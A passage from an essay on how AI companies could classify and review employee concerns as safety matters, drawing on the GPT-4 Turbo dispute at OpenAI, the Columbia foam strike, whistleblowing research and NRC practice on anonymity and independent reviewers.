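Neither Altman nor Murati could have classified the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as a safety matter. A director could have done so and then asked the lawyers what they had said. Their answer wouldn't have settled whether Altman had lied, since he could have misunderstood them, but it would have shown whether anyone had approved skipping the review. Once the model had been reviewed, as it apparently had been, the dispute would have been less urgent, and the directors could have taken their time deciding whether Altman had been honest.

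The procedure might not have saved *Columbia*. A second signature would have been easy to get, because even Rocha had agreed with the managers. Step 5 might have helped more, because it would have barred many of the managers who handled the strike from assigning the label, since they had earlier agreed to fly with foam losses. The cost rule would probably have helped most. Taking a photograph was a small burden compared with losing a shuttle and seven lives, so it was worth doing even if the chance of fatal damage was far below 1 percent.

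### Where the narrow and broad views would decide differently

Someone who holds the narrow view would not label the shortened test a safety matter until the researcher named a specific danger or a rule that set the test's length. For GPT-4 Turbo, they would first ask whether OpenAI's rules required the review. They would label the foam strike a safety matter only if the rule against shedding foam was still being enforced. The procedure allows the label in all three cases before anyone has proved a danger or a breach.

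Someone who holds the broad view without its limit could classify even the pay complaint and the pricing dispute as safety matters because of their indirect effects. The procedure excludes both unless someone names a safety decision that relies on the disputed point.

It also excludes Coxon's objection to the whole AI race, because step 2 concerns a particular system and Coxon named no decision. Labeling the objection a safety matter would send it to a compliance officer, who has no power to settle whether the industry should exist in its present form. The board should discuss it instead.

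OpenAI's October 2024 policy listed only violations of law, regulation or company policy under AI safety. The January 2026 version kept a similar category under misconduct and added one for any good-faith concern about harm. If OpenAI published how many reports it received under each version, outsiders would have some direct evidence of whether a broader category overwhelms an AI company with reports.

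Personal complaints about bullying are harder to place. The Eleventh Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, ruled against Charles Abrahamsen, who argued that his disclosures about bullying in a healthcare setting revealed a substantial and specific danger. The MSPB, the board that hears civil servants' appeals, accepted that a medical professional's complaint about poor security met the same test. That employee had linked these problems to at least two incidents in which patients threatened staff with serious injury. The procedure would label the security complaint a safety matter at once. Bullying would get that label if it stopped people from doing something that keeps others safe, such as reporting a wrong dose.

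### Do more reports help or overload a company?

A procedure that accepts concerns easily could overwhelm the few people able to judge them. The best evidence on reporting volume comes from outside AI. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

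*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the two researchers' figures from an earlier draft. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do. Over the following three years, the heavier user had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. The researchers found no evidence that heavier users were reported to outside regulators more often, which should reassure executives who fear that encouraging complaints will bring in the government.

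Good management could explain these associations, since a well-run company might encourage reports and also stay out of court for other reasons. In the draft, companies with weaker governance did use their systems less. All the data came from clients of NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems, so the study compares heavy users with light users rather than with companies that had no system. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry AI researchers, many of which break no law and haven't yet hurt anyone.

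The study is more useful for predicting what people would report. Human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9 percent of the reports, and workplace safety made up 8.1 percent. Accounting and financial concerns made up only 0.7 percent, even though American law had required the systems in order to handle accounting complaints. An AI company that opens a channel for safety concerns should therefore expect many complaints about managers, and it needs someone to sort reports as they arrive.

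Overload does happen in some industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, kept receiving large numbers of uninformative safety reports about experimental drugs. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022), the agency's Robert Temple attributed this partly to companies' fear of failing to report something, but mainly to the difficulty of judging the reports, especially for a small company with no safety experts. If he is right, a company can reduce the number of such reports more by having competent people sort them early than by narrowing the definition.

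The NRC's *What is an Allegation* also excludes matters that a company has already entered into its own system for correcting faults, unless someone says the follow-up is inadequate. If the testing team had already logged the shortened test and arranged to make up the missing days, a second complaint wouldn't need a new case. The exception is important because a company can easily log a problem without fixing it.

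### People who want the label for other reasons

Stubben and Welch mention the common worry that employees file frivolous complaints to protect their jobs. The procedure limits what they can gain by this. A safety label gets a claim reviewed, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true, make a disclosure legally protected or halt an unrelated disciplinary case. An employee could still file one weak claim after another, and under step 1 reviewers can't dismiss the tenth because the first nine were wrong. They can spend one hour on it instead of 60, which is about as much as a company can do to reduce the work without missing a true claim.

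If disputes are easy to label as safety matters, managers might also tell their staff less. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it outside the company. Moderate whistleblower rewards work as intended, but very large ones can reduce whistleblowing by disrupting this communication. The classification procedure doesn't pay people to report, and a model isn't evidence of how real managers behave. Still, some managers would stop inviting the researcher to launch meetings if a chance remark there could start a 60-hour review. Keeping the first check short and routine should make this less likely.

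### Names and secrets

Removing names from a claim can hide a pattern in one person's behaviour. Toner said the OpenAI directors had acted on a pattern, not on any single incident. If a company removed the names from ten complaints about misleading statements, nobody would notice that they were all about the same executive. Someone outside the teams in dispute should therefore keep the names in a separate file and check it for repeats. Reviewers can then judge the latest claim without knowing whom it is about, and the board can still learn of earlier complaints about the same person.

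If only five people ran a test, removing the names may not hide who complained about it. The NRC tells complainants at the start how far it can protect their identity. It won't accept information off the record, and if someone alleges retaliation, it gives their name to the employer because it couldn't investigate otherwise. An AI company should be equally frank with the researcher about the limits of anonymity.

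Written reasons can also contain secrets. When a complaint reveals a security weakness that might affect many nuclear sites, the NRC repeats the concern in its letter but gives no details of its evaluation or conclusion. An AI company may have to do the same if its reasons describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. The researcher would then have little to appeal against, so whoever hears the appeal needs to see the full reasons even if the researcher can't.

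The company should also tell the researcher in writing who else may see the claim. The Associated Press quotes OpenAI as saying that the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but Korbak says OpenAI was still writing the policies he tried to follow. Attaching a list of permitted recipients to each case would prevent some disputes of this kind.

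### Companies with no independent reviewer

Steps 5 and 6 need at least two people independent of the dispute, one of whom must understand the test. A company of 20 may have no such people. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* explains that EU law requires an internal reporting channel only in organizations with 50 or more staff, but an AI company can build a dangerous model well before it reaches that size.

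Temple told small drug companies without safety experts that they had some obligation to put together a group to assess safety. A small AI company could likewise choose an outside specialist before any dispute begins and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. If it waits until the week of a launch, the manager will probably choose the specialist, and there may be no time to agree on terms. The company can do the other steps itself with a shared document.

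Large companies have the same problem when the dispute involves the people at the top, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. This sequence could be adapted for employees. The paper concedes that escalation outside the company may be hard to arrange while such assessments remain voluntary. A chief executive has little reason to agree to an outside referee, and by the time the board wants one, the two sides may be unable to agree on who it should be.
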